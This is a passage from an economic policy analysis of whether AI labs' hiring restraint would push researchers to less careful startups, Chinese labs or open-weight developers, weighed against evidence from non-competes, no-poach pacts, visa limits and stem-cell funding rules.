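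Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion by December, or about $28 million for each of its 43 people. The investors included Alphabet, the parent company of the lab that Discovery Loop's founders had just left. Dean writes that the company's agents had already run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on its models and infrastructure, and that its staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere. He is a founder who is still recruiting, so he has a strong incentive to say this, but if the claim is even partly right, headcount understates what a small company can do.

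Two researchers also left Anthropic after barely a year to found Mirendil, which raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026). Mirendil intends to sell self-improving AI, the kind of system on which Amodei wants a legal speed limit. The Future of Life Institute's index of nine developers does not include Mirendil, Discovery Loop or Ineffable Intelligence, so there is no comparable measure of how careful they are. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which lets it pursue social aims alongside profit, but this is weak evidence of its safety practices.

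When funding is easy to raise, founders can add jobs without waiting for pay to fall. In the leakage formula, this resembles a rise in η, the elasticity of less careful developers' demand. With 60 percent coverage and a supply elasticity of 0.2, raising η from 1 to 5 increases leakage from 67 to 91 percent and lowers the break-even hazard ratio from 1.5 to 1.1. These elasticities are again made up, and the calculation assumes that the new companies are less careful, which nobody has established.

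The founders above had famous results, but a limit on headcount would mainly affect people without them. Most of those people could not raise a billion dollars and are more likely to join a startup as early employees. Discovery Loop received thousands of applications within 24 hours of its launch, so it too turned nearly everyone away. Twenty companies of its size would employ 860 people, about 4 percent of the number Zeki tracks. While startups stay this small, they can hire only a modest share of displaced researchers, though the ones they hire may be unusually capable.

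The nearest parallel to hiring restraint pushing researchers into startups is among new graduates. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that hiring of new graduates at twelve large technology companies had fallen about 65 percent since 2019. The 2025 graduates of the top 20 US computer science programmes were 45 percent less likely to get an engineering job at one of these companies than graduates a few years earlier, and twice as likely to call themselves founders as the class of 2022. This would be expected if people who cannot get hired start companies instead, but AI tools also made it easier to start a company over the same period, and a graduate without a job may call themselves a founder on LinkedIn without having much of a business. SignalFire also invests in startups, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

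Startups do not always keep the people they attract. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, had hired 20 people from OpenAI for her company, Thinking Machines Lab, before she announced it in February 2025. By the summer of 2026, co-founder Lilian Weng had left and, according to reports, rejoined OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that Barret Zoph also went from Thinking Machines back to OpenAI, then left again within months.

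Large companies also buy teams from startups. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer and part of his startup, Character.ai, then lost him to OpenAI in June 2026. Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, lost its chief executive to Meta. A researcher who leaves a large developer to found a startup may therefore end up at another large developer, which may be more or less careful than the first, so counts of displaced researchers taken after one year and after three could differ considerably.

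### What researchers want

Pay is one reason researchers move, but they give several others. The most sought-after researchers told Axios that they care about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Some want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies go public. Some also fear that AI will soon do much of their work, and want to earn as much as they can while their skills are scarce. Semafor, a news outlet, and G42, an AI company, surveyed 750 AI professionals in the United States, who said that pay mattered to them, but less than cutting-edge projects and the freedom to experiment. Few of the respondents could have been frontier researchers, and people may understate their interest in money in surveys.

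These preferences affect which restraints would make people leave. A limit on pay would mostly drive away people who came for the money. A limit on the number of researchers might give each one more computing power, which could make the lab more attractive to its existing staff. But a ban on certain kinds of research would take away influence and technical freedom, and the researchers who care most about these are often the ones rivals most want to hire.

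Anthropic, a safety-minded lab, tried a mild form of pay restraint in 2025, when Amodei declined to match Meta's enormous offers to AI researchers. He argued that matching them would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. OODAloop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that Amodei said employees were staying anyway. SignalFire's earlier figures fit this account, since 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. But refusing to match one rival's highest offers is far from a cap on pay, and Anthropic's staff also held shares in a fast-growing company. The mix of applicants may also have changed since then. By July 2026, according to an Axios source, Amodei was worried that new people were joining for the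 money rather than the mission.

The effect of freedom to publish is harder to assess. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some commercially sensitive work on generative AI. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline in DeepMind's recruitment coincided with these rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The timing does not show that the rules caused the losses, because DeepMind was also turning from open-ended science to Google's Gemini products, and current and former staff blamed rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. The two published ratios are for 2023 and 2026, so they do not show whether the decline began before or after the rules. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers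 who move from universities to industry publish less and patent more, which suggests that many do accept less freedom to publish in return for other things.

Researchers also follow colleagues to new employers. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon did the same. A lab that turns away a senior scientist may also lose several people who would have followed, and a less careful developer that hires the scientist may gain them.

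### Whether the least concerned researchers move first

Applied to a lab that restrains hiring, Belrose's prediction about who would leave under a national pause implies that, among the people the lab turns away, those least concerned about safety would be the most willing to work for a less careful developer. It does not imply that they change jobs more often in general, because concern about safety can also make people move. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 because he thought OpenAI was putting products before safety.

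The best evidence on the claim comes from outside AI. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, start from a simple model in which a person accepts a job if

w − e − θI ≥ u

Here w is the wage, e is the cost of effort, I is how immoral the job seems, θ is how much the person minds doing immoral work, and u is the value of their best alternative. People with a low θ accept questionable jobs at ordinary pay, while others need a premium of θI. If enough people mind, employers with a bad reputation must pay more and will attract the staff who mind least.

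Swiss pay data fit the first prediction. Industries that people rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7 to 15 percent more per hour, after adjusting for differences in workers, jobs and industries. Weapons and tobacco were among the worst-rated industries. Some of the premium could still reflect factors missing from the data, so Schneider and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments.

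In the first experiment, 240 participants played a game in which they could lie for money at the expense of another player and a children's malaria charity. They then competed for paid work over 15 rounds. In some groups the job was to write dishonest advice that would probably cost the charity money, and in others it was to write honest advice that had little effect on the charity. Participants who had lied for gain in the game held the dishonest job 27 percentage points more often than the rest, but there was no such gap for the honest job.

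The second experiment is closer to the displacement problem because refusing the work could not prevent it. The job moved donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, and computer-controlled workers would fill any vacancy. A human who took the job could give up some pay to reduce the damage, so someone who cared only about results had good reason to take it. Even so, participants with less moral concern were 21.5 points more likely to hold the job. This is a reason to doubt that cautious researchers would join less careful developers and improve them from inside, since those best suited to doing so may stay away.

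People's behavior once they had the job was less predictable. Those doing the harmful work chose the costly, less harmful option 17 percentage points more often than people in a comparable beneficial job chose to do extra good. Schneider and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the higher wages for harmful work explain part of the difference. Across both kinds of work, though, participants with less moral concern chose the costly option in 16 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for the others.

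The comparison with AI depends on whether researchers think it is wrong to work at a less careful developer. The harm in the experiments was plain, whereas people in AI disagree about how dangerous the technology is and which company handles it worst. An older survey from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, asked 160 US AI professionals about projects with Pentagon funding. Their views varied widely, but most were positive or neutral. Many researchers may feel the same way about working at Meta or xAI.

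Even people who have ethical concerns often set them aside. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Of the six factors listed, respondents ranked pay highest and ethical concerns lowest. Among those who had applied to companies whose conduct worried them, only 55 percent explicitly said that learning about the conduct made them less likely to apply. The sample was small, the job market was poor, and the questions covered matters such as privacy and military work rather than catastrophic risks from AI. Experienced researchers have more choice, so they can refuse an offer more easily, but they also have far more money to lose by doing so.

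Students in that survey often argued that if they did not take a job, somebody else would. How much sorting matters depends on whether this is true of frontier AI. If a less careful developer cannot replace the cautious people who refuse to join, their refusal lowers the leakage rate. If it has a fixed number of vacancies and plenty of applicants, it will fill them anyway, and the refusals will only make its staff less cautious.

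## Moves to foreign labs and open-weight developers

Most of the moves described so far were between companies in the United States and Britain. Critics of restraint worry more about moves to foreign labs, usually in China, which US law cannot easily reach, and to open-weight developers, which publish their models' parameters for anyone to download and run. Some developers, such as DeepSeek, are both. Reflection AI is an American startup that builds open-weight models, while ByteDance is a Chinese company that has kept its main models closed. Distance and politics affect how many researchers move abroad, and the danger each one adds after moving depends partly on whether the new employer releases its weights.

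### How many researchers leave for China

The best evidence on departures comes from following the same people over time. The Paulson Institute's original Global AI Talent Tracker sampled 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were doing research at US institutions. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) found that six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten were at Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Five of the ten had become professors, so at most five were working for Chinese companies.

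This suggests that few displaced researchers would go to China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute estimate that 38 percent of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. If that share held among the 300 people in the earlier worked examples, 114 would have Chinese degrees, and about 11 of those would be in China six years later. Even if a rejection tripled that rate, the number would be 34, perhaps half of them at universities.

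The arithmetic is only illustrative. The people in the sample already had places at US institutions in 2019, and nearly half of those who stayed are now professors. A new graduate with no US job offer could be much more likely to leave.

A head count also doesn't show how much one researcher can do. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the strongest open-weight models.

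Research on DeepSeek seems at first to show a much larger flow. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* examined the careers of the 223 researchers behind the company's first five papers. Their update, which the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, covers seven papers and 356 researchers. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China.

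This figure doesn't measure how often Chinese researchers leave the United States, because everyone in the sample had written a paper for a Chinese company. That leaves out nearly all the people who went to the United States and stayed. In the 2025 study, 63 percent of DeepSeek's authors with American ties had spent only one year in the country, which is more like a student exchange than a career at a frontier lab.

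The study is better evidence that DeepSeek depends little on foreign training. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The 80 with any US affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations, though a few famous papers can greatly raise an average. A developer with this many home-trained researchers does not need people whom American labs turn away, although it may still want the best of them. Pay at Chinese labs depends mainly on the Chinese labour market, so a small fall in American pay would give those labs little reason to expand.

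### Researchers who never arrive

The number of researchers coming to the United States has changed more than the number leaving. At NeurIPS 2019, 59 percent of the sampled authors worked at US institutions and 11 percent at Chinese ones. By 2022 the US share had fallen to 42 percent and the Chinese share had risen to 28 percent, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports that the United States was still the most popular place for top researchers to work. However, more Chinese researchers were staying at home.

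More recent figures cover a much wider group of people who write AI papers, file patents or build models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Zeki's data to compare how many of them enter and leave each country. The net flow into the United States, measured as a 12-month rolling average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Europe gained little from this. In 2025, Britain had a net inflow of 5.2, France's was close to zero, and Germany had a net outflow of 2.4. The data leave out talent in China, so they cannot show whether people who would have moved to the United States stayed there instead.

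Hiring restraint can add to leakage even when no researcher emigrates. For example, a graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing who would have joined a US lab might get no offer because of a headcount limit, and join Moonshot instead. She would not appear in any count of people leaving the United States, but a Chinese developer would have one more researcher because of the restraint. The ten departures in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample could therefore be a poor guide to leakage from a lab that recruits heavily overseas.

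### What decides a move abroad

The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that nearly half of the AI-relevant PhD graduates of American universities are not US citizens. Many need an employer to sponsor a visa, so losing an offer from a lab can also mean losing the right to stay in the US. A limit on headcount mostly affects new recruits, so it would affect this group more than a limit on pay for established staff would.

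Some researchers have also felt unwelcome. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa delays that began in 2018, searches of phones and laptops at the border, and prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which failed. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt the US government had racially profiled them. Even so, 87 of the 100 stayed, close to the historical rate of about 90 percent for Chinese doctoral students.

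A researcher from China can now do frontier work there without living far from relatives or working in a second language. Family and language make an American with no ties to China unlikely to move there, and a job at Meta or xAI is much easier to take.

Pay is probably not a barrier for most researchers. The best-paid AI specialists in China now earn about 20 million yuan a year ($2.78 million), according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). That would attract many researchers, though it is well below Meta's largest offers of 2025.

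Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. This gap should discourage some researchers from moving to China and limit what others can do once they arrive.

Travel restrictions could also discourage researchers from moving to China. According to press reports in 2025, Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States, and DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Such limits keep people in China, but they also make a move there harder to reverse, which a researcher in California would have to consider before accepting an offer.

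### Two researchers who went from OpenAI to Tencent

The clearest recent case of a senior researcher moving is Yao Shunyu, also known as Vinces Yao. He studied at Tsinghua and Princeton, then joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on AI agents. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent named him its chief AI scientist, Caixin Global (2026) reported. He was then about 27 and reported directly to Tencent's president. At his first public appearance in the role, he said, "It feels great to be back in China" (Yu, 2026). Chinese media speculated that his pay exceeded 100 million yuan (about $14 million), a figure Tencent dismissed as a rumour, according to The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI*.

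Tian Yonglong followed in July 2026. A source at Tencent confirmed the appointment (Zheng, *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*, 2026). Tian had worked on computer vision and generative models at Google Research, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By September he was reportedly leading Tencent's multimodal models under Yao (TechNode, *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head*, 2026).

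Both men took more senior positions than researchers their age could expect at OpenAI. This fits the earlier evidence that top researchers want influence over what a lab builds. A headcount limit could make such offers more tempting, since a lab that stops growing creates fewer teams to lead.

Tencent still recruits far more people from its Chinese rivals. In about a year, nearly 70 technical staff left Seed, ByteDance's foundation model team, and roughly 30 of them joined Tencent. These figures come from Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026), which quotes a recruiter who thinks ByteDance's losses look dramatic mainly because it employs so many AI staff. He also says that fewer Chinese companies are still building their own foundation models. About a dozen can afford heavy spending on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. However, The Information's *China's AI Model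 Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three large companies from other parts of the tech industry have begun developing language models from scratch. Experienced people from US labs would be valuable to these newcomers, which have no established teams.

### A researcher who left Anthropic over China

Yao, a physicist who shares a surname with Tencent's chief scientist, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about a year later. In his post *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40 percent of his decision to leave to Anthropic's "anti-china statements". He objected particularly to a public announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He reportedly went to Google DeepMind.

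A policy stance helped drive a researcher away from the lab with the highest safety score, but he moved to DeepMind, another American-owned lab with a slightly lower score. Under a hiring restraint, a move like this would count as leakage only if DeepMind had not joined the restraint.

One person's estimate of his own motives is weak evidence, but the case shows how a lab that restrains hiring could lose researchers for reasons unrelated to pay or headcount. Labs often justify their safety policies partly by the need to stay ahead of China. A lab that justified hiring restraint this way might put off some of the Chinese researchers it wanted to keep.

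### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

The three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index scored poorly, but xAI and France's Mistral did too, so nationality is a poor guide to the scores. The index leaves out Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot, so it gives no direct evidence about the company that hired Yao and Tian.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, disputes the idea that China has left AI unregulated. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Before adopting the rules, the government dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that models produce only accurate content. But Abiri argues that these changes were narrow and left the main content and security duties in place. A Chinese developer might earn little credit in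 the index for checks it carries out privately with a regulator.

Other scholars think China's rules are lenient on what matters most. Abiri quotes the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who calls China's approach strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over Western ones. Abiri thinks China's leaders, like America's, treat AI as a race and avoid rules that would slow development.

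For displacement, the scope of China's AI rules matters more than their strictness. The rules apply to products offered to the public and focus heavily on political content. They would barely affect a researcher improving training methods inside a Chinese lab, at least until the model goes on sale. The rules show that the Chinese industry is not lawless, but they are weak evidence that a displaced researcher would add less danger there.

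A move abroad is also harder to correct later. If Congress adopts the kind of speed limit Amodei proposes, it will bind researchers who went to Meta or xAI, but not those who went to Tencent unless China agrees to something similar. Labs that show restraint as a first step towards national legislation should therefore worry more about researchers who leave the country than about those who change employers within it. The difference is smaller if the restraint is meant as a first step towards a treaty with China.

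### Why open weights change the calculation

If a released model proves dangerous, a closed developer can add filters, watch for misuse, suspend customers' accounts or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can do none of this for copies that others have downloaded. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they are doing. Some may want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

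Even a model with a limited release can spread widely. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, and Abiri notes that other developers soon built a family of models from it. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American startups now build on Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen, both Chinese models, because they perform well and cost less to use. The work of a researcher who moves to an open-weight developer can therefore help many other organisations, including rivals in the country the researcher left.

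Publishing weights doesn't change the leakage rate, but it raises the danger that a researcher adds after moving. In the case with 67 percent leakage, the break-even hazard ratio is 1.5. If a researcher would be equally dangerous at either employer when both keep their weights private, the ratio is 1 and restraint helps. If the new employer instead publishes its weights, and four other careless developers each gain a quarter as much from the researcher's work as the employer does, the total danger doubles, the ratio rises to 2, and restraint backfires. The fractions are invented, but the example shows that publication can reverse the result even when the new employer itself is no more reckless than the lab the researcher left.

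The restrained lab can study the published model too. If it learns enough to make up for the researchers it didn't hire, the restraint no longer slows it down.

How much this matters depends on timing. A model that only matches what several other developers have already published gives attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Abiri stresses that leads in AI disappear quickly. On one public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent between January 2024 and February 2025. If others would have published the same capabilities within a few months, the displaced researcher is responsible only for making them available those few months earlier. The danger is much greater if the researcher helps an open-weight developer publish something nobody else was about to release.

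Defenders of open weights say this accounting leaves out the benefits. Researchers outside the labs can examine a downloaded model's internal workings, retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, and repeat one another's experiments on a version that does not change. Companies that sell access only through their own servers rarely allow all of this. Open models also let universities and poorer countries use AI without depending on a few American companies. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Chinese official Wu Zhaohui said every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and called for AI to be made available as open source.

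Safety research is a good reason to want some capable open-weight models, but it is a weaker defence of displacement. Outside researchers can already download many models, so one more engineer at an open-weight developer adds little to what they can study unless the next model behaves in new ways. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in stronger models, and outside researchers would then benefit from having the weights. But attackers would get the weights at the same time, and a lab could instead give selected researchers controlled access. The benefit is larger if the person who moves works on safety, because better testing might help an open-weight developer find a serious problem while it can still withhold the model.

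### Which open-weight developers could hire them

Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models. An American researcher could move there without the visa and language obstacles that limit moves to China. In Europe, Mistral has already gained from DeepMind's weaker recruiting. It publishes the weights of many of its models and has a low safety score, so it is a more worrying destination than its size suggests. Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, has hired a few people from ByteDance's Seed team to strengthen its training systems.

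Moves to open-weight developers could be more common than moves abroad. If a San Francisco lab restrained its hiring and turned away 300 people, few of them would probably join labs in Beijing. But a well-funded open-weight developer in the United States could hire dozens, and everyone else would gain access to what they built.

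## Displacement measured under other hiring restrictions

The best evidence on what skilled people do when a rule closes off their usual options comes from outside AI. Economists have studied inventors under non-compete clauses, engineers whose employers secretly agreed not to recruit from one another, companies that could not get visas for foreign staff, and stem cell scientists who lost access to federal money. None of these restrictions was meant to slow a dangerous technology, and only the engineers' employers chose to limit their own hiring.

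### Non-compete clauses in Michigan

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor, usually for a year or two after leaving. A 1905 Michigan statute made these clauses unenforceable. In 1985 the state legislature passed an antitrust law that repealed this statute along with several other old ones, apparently without meaning to change the rules on non-competes. Companies often put such clauses in contracts even where courts won't enforce them, so many Michigan employees probably became bound by clauses that were unenforceable when they signed.

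Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, used patents to follow inventors' careers before and after the change. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent named a new employer in a new state. They matched Michigan inventors with similar ones in ten states that never enforced the clauses, such as California, and counted only moves to states in that group.

In Michigan, the share of patents that revealed such a move rose from 0.24 percent before the change to 0.32 percent after it, while in the comparison states it fell from 0.20 to 0.13 percent. Relative to the trend in those states, Michigan's rate doubled. But the moves were rare, and the difference comes to about 15 extra moves for every 10,000 patents. From 1975 to 2005, about four in five of the inventors who left Michigan went to places that did enforce non-competes.

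Michigan's car industry was struggling in the 1980s, so inventors might have left anyway. Marx and colleagues tested this and found no similar outflow from Ohio, a neighbouring state with similar economic problems, and no rise in transfers between offices of the same company, which a non-compete would not affect. The result also held when they left out moves to California. In the result most relevant to displacement, moves from Michigan to states that enforced non-competes fell while moves to other states rose, so more inventors were choosing places where the rule did not apply.

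Marx and colleagues conclude that the most productive inventors left more than others did. Among inventors with above-median citations, the change in the rate of moving was 187 percent higher in Michigan than in the comparison states, against 46 percent higher for the rest. However, much of the gap comes from the comparison states, where highly cited inventors became far less likely to move. In Michigan, the rate rose more for the less cited group. Leaving out California and Connecticut, which account for most of that fall, reduces the figures to 76 and 25 percent, and the regression estimates no longer show a larger effect for the highly cited.

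The evidence on collaboration is firmer, because inventors who had worked with many co-inventors responded more strongly whether or not the analysis includes those two states. They probably heard about more jobs and were known to more employers outside Michigan.

The main weakness is that patents show a move only if the inventor files both before and after it. They would miss an inventor who moved to California and stopped patenting, or one who stayed in Michigan but changed fields to avoid a lawsuit.

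The Michigan case is better evidence about AI labs' existing staff than about people the labs turn away. A no-poach agreement, like the Michigan rule, limits where employees can go next, and the best-connected researchers would probably be the first to hear from labs outside the agreement. Michigan inventors had to move to another state to escape the rule, which must have kept down the number who left.

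### The Silicon Valley no-poach agreements

In the 2000s Apple, Google, Intel and several other technology companies secretly agreed not to recruit one another's employees. Slides by the economist Matthew Gibson quote an exchange in which Apple's Steve Jobs asked Google's Eric Schmidt to stop his recruiters from approaching Apple staff. Schmidt apologised and promised that the recruiter would be "terminated within the hour".

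The US Department of Justice began investigating the agreements in 2009, and they collapsed. Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, used the investigation to estimate how much the agreements had held down pay. Using salaries that employees had reported to the website Glassdoor, he compared pay at the colluding companies with pay at others before and after the investigation began. The comparison group included Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco, according to IZA World of Labor's *Employer market power in Silicon Valley*.

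Gibson found that the agreements reduced salaries at the colluding companies by 5.6 percent. An earlier version of the paper put the figure at 4.8 percent, so the estimate depends somewhat on method. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the loss at around $28,000 per affected worker over five years. Workers lost at least $3.1 billion in total, and the companies paid $435 million in damages.

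Gibson calls the effect surprisingly large. Nearly nine in ten of the affected workers had a degree, and many could have taken their skills to companies outside the agreements. A promise not to recruit from a few rivals should have had little effect on people with that many options.

The colluding companies' staff earned less because they had fewer rival offers to bargain with. In the leakage formula, pay falls because restrained labs offer fewer jobs, but these companies had not agreed to employ fewer people. Their staff also moved less often, according to Gibson's 2019 draft. In the short run, then, a no-poach agreement tends to keep people where they are rather than displace them.

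A no-poaching agreement also leaves employees underpaid, and any company outside the agreement can take advantage of that, as Facebook did. Court papers from the employees' lawsuit show that Google executives approached Facebook in 2008 about its hiring of Google staff. Sheryl Sandberg, who had recently left Google to become Facebook's chief operating officer, said in a written declaration that she declined to limit that hiring. Facebook went on recruiting, and in November 2010 Google announced a 10 percent pay rise for all its employees. The employees' lawyers cited the rise as evidence that competition from one company outside the agreements could raise pay.

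Facebook had around 2,000 employees at the time, and Google had more than 20,000. A company outside a pact can evidently put pressure on it without being large, if it is growing fast and wants the same people. But less than two months before it announced the pay rise, Google had also settled with the Department of Justice, and the pay rise may partly reflect that settlement, which barred Google from making such agreements.

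Google could respond to Facebook's recruiting by offering higher pay, but a lab that had accepted a limit on pay could not. It would keep losing people for as long as a competitor without that limit wanted them. Meta, formerly Facebook, would be an obvious candidate for that competitor today, given its offers to AI researchers in 2025.

Gibson's estimate has two weaknesses as a guide to displacement. The investigation coincided with a deep recession, which may have affected the colluding companies differently from the others. More importantly, he measured pay rather than where people went to work, so his results do not show how many people the agreements eventually sent to companies outside them.

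### Visa limits and jobs abroad

The H-1B visa lets US employers hire foreign graduates for specialist jobs, and many software companies depend on it. In 2004 the number of new visas available fell sharply. A multinational that could not bring an engineer to California could still employ one at a subsidiary in another country. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) linked visa records to data on the foreign operations of US multinationals to measure how often companies did this.

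NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020) reports that after the visa restriction, companies that relied heavily on skilled foreign workers increased employment at their foreign affiliates 27 percent more than less dependent companies did. Glennon estimates that multinationals hired 0.4 employees abroad for each visa refusal, and that the most globalised companies hired 0.9. Much of the growth in foreign employment was in China, India and Canada.

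Glennon measured something importantly different from leakage, though these figures resemble leakage rates of 40 and 90 percent. If hiring restraint leaked at those rates, the break-even hazard ratios would be 2.5 and 1.1.

The new jobs were at the same companies. An AI lab that hired in London or Toronto instead of San Francisco would presumably apply the same safety practices there, so the researchers would be no more dangerous. But the lab would still grow as usual, which would defeat the purpose of the restraint. Glennon's result is better read as a measure of how readily employers get around a limit they dislike. Frontier labs already have offices in several countries, so the 0.9 is more relevant to them than the 0.4. A limit that covered only a lab's American staff would probably achieve very little.

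Glennon's estimate also tracks employers' hiring rather than what happened to the people refused visas. The engineer hired in Bangalore may not be the one who failed to get a visa. That person might have joined a local company, moved to a third country or found a job with a competitor of the firm that wanted to hire them. So the remaining 0.6 does not represent people who stopped working in the field. The estimate does not show how many people took jobs with competitors, the outcome that matters most for AI labs.

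Another reason for caution is that companies with many H-1B workers differ from companies with few. Software firms rely heavily on the visas, and India's software industry was growing quickly in those years, so some of these firms might have expanded there even if the visa rules hadn't changed.

### Limits on funding for stem cell research

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, and scientists quickly saw their medical value. Obtaining them usually meant destroying an embryo, which many Americans considered wrong. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for embryonic stem cell research only on cell lines that already existed. Private donors, companies and state governments could still fund research on newer lines, but a scientist who used both federal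 and other money had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate, often in different laboratories.

This case is fairly similar to a lab that stops hiring for one kind of work, because the largest funder of academic biology withdrew from part of a promising field, and scientists who disagreed could look for support elsewhere.

#### Did scientists leave?

Many people feared that President Bush's 2001 limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research would drive scientists out of the United States. Roger Pedersen, a well-known stem cell scientist, left the University of California at San Francisco for Britain that year and cited the political uncertainty, though he had decided to leave before Bush announced the policy.

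Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, asked scientists about their plans and received usable answers from 365 stem cell scientists and 1,029 biomedical researchers in less controversial fields. Among those who ran their own laboratories, 34 percent of the stem cell scientists said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 percent of the others. Stem cell scientists in states with their own restrictive laws were particularly likely to expect a move. With other factors held constant, working in such a state was associated with a likelihood score about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale.

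A second article from the same survey, quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), found that stem cell laboratory heads were 1.6 times as likely as their peers to have received a job offer in the past year and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12 percent had offers both from abroad and from within the United States.

The ratio of 5.3 is weak evidence of an exodus because it rests on very few cases. BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?* quotes the article's own warning that there were too few international offers "to draw firm conclusions". An offer also doesn't mean that a scientist moved, and scientists in a fashionable field get more offers whatever the government does. Only about a third of the stem cell scientists Levine contacted gave usable answers, and those who were thinking of leaving may have been more likely to reply.

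The addresses on scientists' publications suggest that few moved abroad. Moves by those working on human embryonic stem cells rose briefly around 2003, then fell back.

California attracted stem cell scientists more strongly than any foreign country did. In November 2004 its voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. About 34 percent of the job offers that stem cell scientists reported were in California, compared with 11 percent of offers in other biomedical fields. Critics quoted in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush* replied that California would have been a leader in the field with or without the vote. That is probably true, but it does not explain why the state's share of offers was so much larger for stem cells than for the rest of biomedicine.

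Thirty-seven percent of laboratory heads named the strength of the network of collaborators as the most important factor in a possible move, while only 15 percent named state funding. The same preference among AI researchers would favour labs that already employ many good researchers, whether or not those labs restrain hiring.

#### Did the research stop?

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured research output instead of researchers' movement. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and counted later citations by American authors and by everyone else separately. To allow for the general spread of science to other countries, they did the same for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that scientists had also discovered in the late 1990s and that no funding rule affected.

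| Period | US follow-on research relative to research elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–03 | 59% lower |
| 2004–07 | 29% lower |

By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Output at the top 25 American universities fell in 2002 and 2003 but then returned almost to where it would otherwise have been, while other American institutions recovered only partly. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 and showed no effect after that.

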